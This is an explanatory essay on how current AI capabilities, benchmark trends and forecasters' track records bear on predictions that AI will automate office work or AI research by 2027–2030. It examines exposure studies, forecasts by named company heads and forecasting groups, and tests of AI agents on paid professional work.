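# Will AI improve fast enough to meet the automation forecasts for the next few years?

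## What an automation forecast claims

An automation forecast is a prediction that machines will take over some kind of work by some date. The forecasts that draw the most attention today are about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly language models. Company heads, forecasters and researchers predict that these systems will take over much office work, or AI research itself, between 2027 and 2030. Whether they are right depends mainly on what AI systems can do now, how fast they improve, and how far they still fall short of the work in question. But many of these forecasts are too vague to test, because almost any future would fit them.

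### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, including code. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which are set by training. In the first stage of training, which needs only large quantities of text, software adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning needs well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a result that a program or a model can grade, and much office work does not fit that description.

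An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to work through many steps towards a goal. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* gives the simplest definition as a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. The model picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model picks again. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents more strictly, as systems that also make plans, cope with uncertain outcomes along the way, and need little or no human oversight. The amount of oversight matters a lot for automation forecasts, because an agent that needs a person at every step saves little human work.

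The software around the model is called a harness. It gives the model tools, manages its input and runs its steps. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, and a better harness can raise the score even if the model is unchanged.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Scoring is easy when the model only has to answer a question. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that agents are harder to evaluate because they act over many turns, change whatever they are working on, and adapt to what they find. A common summary of such tests is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work.

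### Capability, use and jobs

People who say that AI will take over some occupation usually make three claims without distinguishing them. The capability claim is that AI can do the tasks. The use claim is that firms will have AI do them. The jobs claim is that the people who did those tasks will lose their jobs. Each claim requires different evidence: tests of AI systems for capability, surveys of firms for use, and employment statistics for jobs.

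One of these claims can be true while another is false. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, points out that a task may be within reach of AI and still cost more to automate than the wages it would save. It also makes several points about law, institutions and the organisation of firms. A job can also disappear without its tasks being automated. The brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their trade when offices bought computers.

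The best-known forecast to run together claims about what AI can do and claims about jobs is Geoffrey Hinton's. Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a Toronto conference ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are now in higher demand than they were then, partly because an ageing population needs more scans, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* The article argues that Hinton was nonetheless not wrong about the technology, citing the more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. That seems generous, because a tool can usefully flag urgent scans or measure organs without reading scans better than a radiologist does. Hinton's advice also assumed that AI could replace radiologists if it read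 scans better, but reading scans is only one of their tasks. They also check what they see against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, tell people, and sign the report.

How much the bundle matters depends on how the tasks fit together. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which they multiply: one badly done task spoils the whole output, as one faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a job has *n* tasks, a worker has *h* hours, and the quality of each task is the worker's productivity *a* times the hours spent on it. A worker who splits the time evenly produces (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. Now the firm automates *k* of the tasks at a fixed quality *θ*, and the worker spreads the same hours over the rest. Output becomes

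*θ*^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*).

If a machine takes over five of a worker's ten tasks, the worker has twice as much time for each of the other five, and the gains multiply. Output then rises as long as the machine does its five tasks more than half as well as the worker did. So partial automation can make a worker more valuable to the firm, though the model assumes that spending twice the time on a task doubles its quality, which is optimistic for most office work.

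When each worker produces more, whether a firm employs more people depends on how much more its customers buy. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and later each makes ten. If people buy the same number of calculators, nine of the workers lose their jobs. If lower prices attract enough new buyers, the firm hires more workers.

The number of tasks in a job also matters. If a job has twenty tasks, automating one does not remove a salary, because a person is still needed for the other nineteen. Automating the last remaining task does remove the salary, so the firm will spend far more to do it. For this reason, Imas worries more about lorry drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on most indices of AI exposure. A reader commented under the essay that workers in jobs of this kind could become more valuable each year and then suddenly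 lose their jobs. If that is right, steady employment today is weak evidence about employment after the last task is automated.

The jobs claim depends on many economic factors that no test of an AI system can measure. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, is making a jobs claim when he says that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Strong evidence about what AI can do would support only one part of that claim.

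### Automation, assistance and exposure

Automation here means that an AI system does a task from start to finish, and a person at most checks the result. Assistance means that a person does the task with help from AI. A model that drafts a letter assists the accountant who then rewrites half of it. If an agent matches the month's invoices to payments and the accountant only checks the mismatches, the agent has automated that task, but not the accountant's job.

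Exposure is a looser notion and is often misread. It is the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle speed up or do, so it lumps automation and assistance together. The figures that made the term famous come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The study used 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Human raters and, separately, the language model GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for each task by at least half, with no loss of quality. Some tasks met this threshold with the model alone, while others would meet it only with additional software built on the model. The results depend heavily on how one counts the second group.

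| What counts as exposed | Average share of tasks, human raters | Workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks the model alone would speed up | 15% | 3% |
| The same, plus tasks that need further software, at half weight | 31% | 19% |
| The same, with those tasks at full weight | 47% | up to 49% |

The headline figures, from the middle row, were that about 19% of US workers could see at least half of their tasks affected and about 80% could see at least a tenth affected. These figures are not a forecast. The abstract includes a disclaimer that the paper makes no prediction about when such models will be developed or when firms will adopt them, and the paper's definition of exposure doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. On the widest measure, the human raters gave mathematicians and tax preparers a score of 100%, which doesn't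 mean that either profession was expected to disappear.

Many people still read exposure as a forecast of job losses. Imas observes that people who are told a job is 80% exposed picture 80% of it disappearing. When Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put a ranking of exposed occupations online as a weekend project, it spread as a list of doomed jobs, although his site carried a caveat. He later explained that the scores were a quick, machine-generated measure of how digital each job is. *Vi ved ikke, hvor mange job AI vil koste* (Morsing, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at the Danish centre CAISA that the public often takes figures about tasks as concrete predictions of job losses. Even the ILO brief, which argues at length that exposure is no forecast, misdescribes the study as asking ChatGPT whether it could perform tasks as well as a human in half the time. The 2023 rubric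 asks whether a *person assisted by the model* would need half the time.

A high exposure score still carries some information about what AI might automate. Eloundou and colleagues chose a high threshold, and when they labelled tasks themselves, it corresponded closely to whether the software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. But the score comes with no date or success rate, and it rests on the judgement of raters who mostly did not work in the occupations they rated.

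Estimates of exposure also depend on the method. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* describes a comparison in which the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model used, although each model had the same information about the occupations. When the scores were linked to local employment data, one model's scores predicted job losses and another's predicted gains. Among the indices that the ILO compares, the correlation between exposure and wages ranges from −0.56 for an index from 2017 to 0.54 for one from 2018, so they differ even on whether high or low earners are more exposed.

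Official projections show growth in many of the US occupations most exposed to AI, according to the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025). OpenAI's economists call exposure alone "too blunt a measure" of near-term disruption, as quoted by Kollmeyer in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. They put 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term. Even among those jobs, they expect reorganisation or growth more often than outright losses.

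### What a checkable forecast must state

To be testable, an automation forecast has to state which work AI will automate, what share of it, how reliably, by what date, and under what conditions. "AI will automate most office work" is vague about the work and the share, and it leaves out the reliability, date, and conditions.

"Office work" might mean whatever people do at a computer, or it might include meetings and negotiations. Raters in the exposure study had trouble with meetings and negotiations because AI could help with them only if several people changed their habits at once. "Most" is also unclear without a unit. Half of the tasks on a list can take up a small part of the working day, and counting tasks without weighing their importance led Eloundou and colleagues to the odd result that barbers were fairly exposed.

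Such a forecast gives neither a level of reliability nor a date. On a loose reading, an agent that fails half the time and one that fails once in a thousand attempts both "automate" the work, but only the second could work without close supervision. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, did better in 1965 by giving a date. He predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, and by 1985 everyone could see that the prediction had failed.

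Conditions cover such things as price, the amount of human checking, and whether the law lets firms buy the systems. They have to be as checkable as the rest and fixed in advance, or they become excuses. Here is one way to rewrite the sentence:

> By 31 December 2029, AI agents on general sale in the United States will be able to automate tasks that took up more than half of the hours US office workers spent at a computer in 2026. A task counts if experienced people from that occupation judge that an agent succeeds in at least 95 of 100 attempts. The total cost must be below the wages of a person doing the task, and checking may take at most a tenth of the time that person would need for the task. The forecast lapses if a new law bars the sale of the most capable models.

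Someone could now test the forecast by drawing 1,000 tasks from the office work of 2026, with each task's chance of selection proportional to the hours people spent on it, and having the agents attempt them. If only 380 of the tasks pass, the forecast was wrong. The particular numbers are debatable, and debating them is useful because two people who agreed with the vague sentence may discover that one meant 80% reliability and the other 99%.

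The rewritten sentence is only a capability claim. A use claim would have to give the share of those hours that firms have handed to agents. A jobs claim would have to give an employment figure, such as a one-fifth fall in US office jobs between 2026 and the end of 2029. Any one of these forecasts could fail while another came true.

Once the claim is clear, the next step is to compare the work the forecast covers with what agents can finish today at the reliability it requires. The step after that is to measure how fast this gap is closing. Benchmark trends can mislead if the benchmarks leave out part of the work, such as fitting models into real jobs or training them on tasks that are hard to grade, so the assessment has to include that work too. It also has to cover inputs, because the pace will hold only as long as developers can find enough computing power, money and electricity. Expert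 opinion comes last because experts disagree widely, and their reasons are easier to weigh once it is clear which of these steps they disagree about.

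## The forecasts for 2027 to 2030, and how earlier ones turned out

Most of the well-known forecasts for 2027 to 2030 lack something needed to test them. Company heads tend to give a date and the share of work that will be automated, but no way to measure that share. Forecasting groups define their terms more carefully, but each group does so differently, so their dates are hard to compare without reading the definitions.

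### What company heads and forecasters now predict

Amodei made his forecast about entry-level jobs in an interview with the news site Axios in May 2025. Farsight, the magazine of a Danish institute for futures studies, quotes him as saying that AI could wipe out half of these jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest. Because he said "could", it will be hard to call the forecast wrong if this doesn't happen. The unemployment figure is more useful, since governments publish it every month. In November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported Amodei's warning with the same five-year horizon, but about "some" entry-level jobs. May 2030 is still the date to judge the forecast by, because the deadline would never arrive if the five years restarted with each repetition.

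Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that he expected AI to reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, according to TechRadar's *I think we’re going to have a human-level performance*. The 18 months end in August 2027. Angelo (2026) reported the interview in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, under a headline about *all* white-collar work.

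In another interview in June 2026, Suleyman objected, correctly, that he had said "tasks" and not "jobs". IT Magazine's *Microsofts KI-Chef* prints his answer in German. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, and Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, both treated the interview as a reversal on jobs, but his forecast changed more in other respects. He now described AI as a way to get routine work done faster, which is assistance, whereas in February he had said "fully automated". He also seemed to drop the date, allowing that people could argue over whether the change would take a few years, a decade or twenty years.

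OpenAI's best-known date is its target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it repeated in its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026). A company can sensibly set a target that it has only an even chance of meeting, so the date is weaker evidence of what OpenAI expects than a forecast would be. OpenAI will probably also be the one to judge whether it has met the target. In the same post, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction.

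Two forecasts from Anthropic fall due very soon. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that the industry was six to twelve months away from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish, as Observer (2026) reports. The company has also predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches Nobel laureates in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* rewrote that prediction so that it could fail, and gave it a probability of about 6%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.)

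The most aggressive forecast that defines its terms properly comes from the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecast about the AI researcher assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, so anyone who wants to grade it should decide now how long a pause would count as substantial. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that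 dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Larger panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year is 2050. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, said 2047. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

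In July 2026, the median date on the forecasting website Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To qualify, one system must pass a long conversation test, an exam across many subjects and a programming test, and assemble a model car from instructions. A system could therefore automate all office work and still not qualify if it couldn't assemble the car. The site's question about "weakly general" AI doesn't require robotics, and its median date was August 2028, but its tests include school mathematics and an old video game, which are weak evidence of whether AI can do office work.

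AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the researchers were asked about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap shows how much a question's wording can affect even experts' forecasts.

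| Forecast | Work | Level | Date | Condition | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Half gone, unemployment at 10–20% | By May 2030 | None, but only "could" | Jobs |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Software engineering | Most of it, start to finish | By January 2027 | None | Capability, perhaps use |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Professional work at a computer | Most tasks "fully automated" | By August 2027 | None | Capability and use together |
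| OpenAI, September 2026 | AI research | An automated researcher | March 2028 | A target | Capability |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI research | AI alone preferred to the best humans without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Capability |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All white-collar work | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Development as fast as is feasible | Capability |
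| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Capability |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A set of tests, one with a robot | Passes all of them | Median October 2032 | None | Capability |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | Better and cheaper than people | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | Capability |

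Different definitions explain some of the spread, but they make the biggest disagreement harder to explain. The institute's bar is AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional, while the AI Futures Project's higher bar is AI that is better than the top experts. The higher bar should give the AI Futures Project the later date, but its members see roughly an even chance before 2028, while the institute's median expert gives 2050. The institute ran its survey half a year before the November update, but half a year of news can hardly account for a gap of more than twenty years.

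### Scenarios that look like forecasts

Some of the most quoted numbers about AI and jobs come from scenarios, not predictions. In November 2026, Rai's *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk* reported a worldwide five-year estimate by JP Morgan Wealth Management, which the bank called an illustrative scenario. The bank assumed that half of firms' AI spending goes towards replacing jobs they would otherwise have filled, and that the AI costs about half as much as the workers it replaces.

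On the simplest reading, these two assumptions nearly settle the answer. Suppose firms spend *S* a year on AI, a share *r* of the money goes on replacing workers, and the AI costs a fraction *c* of a worker's pay *w*. The number of jobs replaced is then

*rS* / (*cw*).

Because *r* and *c* are both one half, they cancel, and the result is spending on AI divided by average pay. If the AI cost as much as the workers, the estimate would fall from 24 million jobs to 12 million. The formula does not account for whether AI can do the work. To get its figure of 16 million jobs for the United States, the bank also had to assume that two-thirds of the losses would occur there. The bank thought AI was more likely to change existing jobs than eliminate them.

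Anthropic's labour-market scenarios of September 2026 also describe what would follow if certain assumptions held. Such exercises are useful for planning. But the bank's figure of 24 million jobs is conditional, so citing it as a forecast is a mistake. If those jobs still exist in 2031, that won't prove the bank wrong, because firms may have spent the money differently than it assumed.

### How the company heads' earlier forecasts turned out

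Hinton made his forecast about radiologists in 2016, so even the longer of his two deadlines, ten years, has now arrived. US employment of radiologists has risen by about 10% over roughly three years, according to the labour-market data in Farsight. His advice to stop training them was plainly bad. People can still disagree about whether software reads scans better than radiologists do, because he did not specify which scans or how to compare errors.

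Amodei's forecast about code had a much shorter deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't say whose code. The forecast failed for the world's programmers as a whole, but came closer at his own company, Anthropic. Observer reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's own figure, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), was lower, with its model Claude writing over 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026.

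So even on the most favorable reading, Amodei's forecast was too early. But Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of modest growth from there would have been much further off. Writing code is also only one part of a programmer's job, so AI can write 80% of the code without doing 80% of the job.

Forecasts of job losses have done worst so far, though the main one doesn't end for more than three years. The early end of Amodei's range, May 2026, passed without anything like the losses he described. US white-collar employment kept rising over about three years, with 7% more software developers and 21% more paralegals, although Farsight notes that routine back-office roles were an exception. Angelo cites a count of about 55,000 US job cuts related to AI in 2025, far fewer than the forecast loss of half of all entry-level office jobs. According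 to Mousicos, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted in May 2026 that he had expected more of these jobs to be gone by then and that his "intuitions were just off".

Many other statements can never be graded. According to Angelo, Elon Musk said in January 2026 that AGI could arrive that year, but not that it would. Angelo also reports that the head of Ford said AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States, but gives no date for that forecast.

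### AI 2027 and its grades

Among forecasters who expect fast progress, the AI Futures Project has the best-documented record. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Unlike JPMorgan's scenario, it was an attempt at prediction, and it gave many numbers so that people could check them.

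Many readers were misled by the year in the title of *AI 2027*, which was the authors' *mode*, the single most likely year. Their *medians*, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of the forecast AI arriving, were later, because AI might take much longer than expected but can't take much less time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 as 2028 and presents the scenario as a fast case. When the authors later published new medians, several newspapers compared them with the old mode and reported a larger delay than there had been. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the errors.

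In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland said that he and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely outcome for important matters, such as timing and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. A wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the AI 2027 scenario.

The AI Futures Project published the first grades of its AI 2027 scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares how far each measure had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would. Overall, the measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change the scenario puts twelve months away takes about eighteen.

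Individual results varied widely around this average. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of that shortfall. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

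Even careful scoring of a forecast can leave room for dispute. On the time horizon for coding tasks, which the testing organisation METR estimates, progress ran at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the authors' model, but at 0.66 times when compared with the graph they first published, which contained an error. The averaging method also mattered. The average across all fifteen predictions was 75% of the predicted pace, but the authors preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen were about computing power.

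A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the measure most central to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, the critic estimated that actual progress was only 17% of what was predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the predicted level. That is good evidence of AI's commercial value, but it doesn't address the objection about research.

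In August 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to 70–90%. Some of the rise may come from no longer counting the old predictions, which included the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. The group also conceded that it had seen no sign of China's government pulling the country's AI projects together, which the scenario has happening in mid-2026. It said its biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by the survey it had chosen.

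By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later. This measure had previously been the furthest behind the scenario. Either research sped up abruptly during 2026, or at least one of the measurements was poor. METR would not have been surprised if progress at Anthropic was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as in the past.

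### Forecasters who keep changing their dates

The authors have also kept a record of their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. The entries up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's published clarification. The April 2026 entries apply the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

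| Stated in | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

During 2025 both men moved their dates later. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model of AI progress, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. This was in large part because the group now expected AI to help less with research before coding was fully automated.

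In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) They gave several reasons, including that newly tested models had continued the fast growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo's date also moved because of his judgement of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

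The November 2026 revision was larger. Zvi reports that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest single reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, a speed-up the forecasters now thought was larger than they had before. In December 2025 they had lowered their view of it and moved their dates later. Much of their forecast depends on this speed-up, which is very hard to measure.

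Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of the authors assumed this, but the published materials implied the opposite. The older and newer dates therefore aren't fully comparable.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, so not every revision is a failure. But the size of the revisions shows how uncertain the dates are. In the seven months after April 2025, Lifland added four years to his median date for AGI. In a single later update, he moved his median date for an AI researcher about three years earlier.

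### How the cautious forecasters did

Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known slow forecast in October 2025, when he said AGI was still about a decade away. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines behind *AI 2027*, quotes him on what was holding back coding agents: "Actually making it work." FutureSearch had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters did.

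Nobody can grade Karpathy's forecast before 2035, and he gave no milestones for the years between. Kokotajlo and colleagues found that coding agents improved faster in the following months than even they had expected, which fits poorly with his forecast. But his decade is an estimate of the time agents need to gain all the abilities they still lack, and the others could improve slowly even if coding improves quickly.

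The panels' forecasts are easier to judge because they often concern a specific test. In a large 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert in the field said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'.

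Lifland made the same kind of mistake. In July 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two well-known benchmarks, and his median for AGI at the time was still about 2050. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved from 2060 to 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

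Panels sometimes overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. The respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the AI Futures Project gives the actual score as 81%. But they predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn.

Two other scorecards give a sense of how accurate such forecasts usually are. Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions that look only a year ahead, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It counts three major predictions as on track, four as undecided and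 one, that openly available models would fade away, as clearly wrong.

### How far to trust either side

Forecasters who predicted fast progress have the better record on capabilities that a test can measure. Developments that *AI 2027* put a year away have taken roughly thirteen to eighteen months, if one accepts its authors' grades, and the Olympiad medal came in less than half the time experts had expected. A reader who discounted the fast forecasts by a third would have done better than one who followed the expert panels. However, the fast forecasters have mostly graded themselves, on measures they chose.

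Forecasters who expected AI to change jobs slowly have been right so far. Hinton was wrong about demand for radiologists, Altman concedes that he expected too much too soon, and Amodei's forecast will come true only if there is a dramatic change by 2030. The errors so far were largely due to what firms and customers did, so they are no reason to doubt the AI Futures Project's forecast of AI capabilities.

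Neither record includes the forecasts that matter most, that AI will do the whole of an office occupation or the whole of AI research to a stated standard, because no one has yet been able to grade one. The fast forecasters' successes were in predicting benchmarks, revenue and code, and automating all white-collar work is a further step. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but with a margin of at least three or four years, since its own forecasters have recently changed their estimates by that much.

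## How much paid work AI agents can finish today

The most direct way to measure what AI can automate is to give it work that people are paid to do and have someone judge the results. Several groups have built such tests since 2025, and the scores vary widely. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 73.5% of the tasks in one test of banking, consulting and legal work, but scored zero on the legal tasks in another. Because the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the tests.

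### Tasks that come with everything the model needs

The test with the most tasks is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers started from the O*NET task descriptions, as the exposure study did, and had GPT-4 pick out the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They collected about 12,000 written examples of these tasks, ran them through 41 models, and had people with experience of the work rate the answers. Most of the tasks would take a person one to ten hours. Each prompt had to contain all the information the model needed, and the researchers limited answers to 700 words.

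The raters judged how a manager would receive each answer, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that the answer met the minimum and needed no edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. Across all models, including old and small ones, 60% of answers got at least a 7, 49.7% got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' share of acceptable answers rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data. If that pace continued, they would reach 88–97% on most of the tasks by 2030. The researchers call this an upper bound, because computing power may not keep growing as fast as it has.

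These figures are not shares of all work, because the screening removed every task in which a language model was unlikely to help. Many of the remaining tasks are only partly text. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest pass rate of any job family, at 69%, but the models did only the written part of those jobs, not the physical repairs.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, favouring those with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. The model gets a request, usually with reference files, and has to return a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck.

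For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. The graders could sometimes guess the author from the style (the model Grok occasionally mentioned its own name), and they agreed only 71% of the time. The comparisons also don't measure whether the work was usable. The model can win when both reports are poor, and work that loses narrowly may still be good enough for a manager to accept.

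Some failures were easy to fix. GPT-5 left stray black squares in more than half of the PDF files it made. When the researchers added a general instruction to check the output carefully, the squares disappeared and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

The 47.6% is now more than a year old, and today's models would almost certainly do better. But GDPval-AA, a popular later version, ranks models only against each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 on it, over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5. The points are Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons. A lead that size is real progress, but an employer can't tell from it how either model compares with a professional.

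### Whole projects and scattered files

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), built by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold samples of their past work. The projects cover fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the written brief and the input files. Three trained evaluators then decide by majority whether its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

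At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. They were mostly cheap, worth a combined $1,720 out of about $144,000, or 1.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had risen to 15.8% by mid-2026, for Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. With so few projects, chance alone could move the top score by four or five percentage points either way. Developers have since released stronger models.

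Part of the sixfold rise came from the harness. The first agents could spend at most $30 on a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Fable 5 could spend $150 and take up to 24 hours, on a computer with more than thirty professional programs, while a second agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision. Including these improvements seems fair, since an automation forecast is about the best system a firm could put together, but it means the rise doesn't measure progress in models alone. Even at launch, GPT-5 scored 0.8% with one harness and 1.7% with another, though the difference was only two projects.

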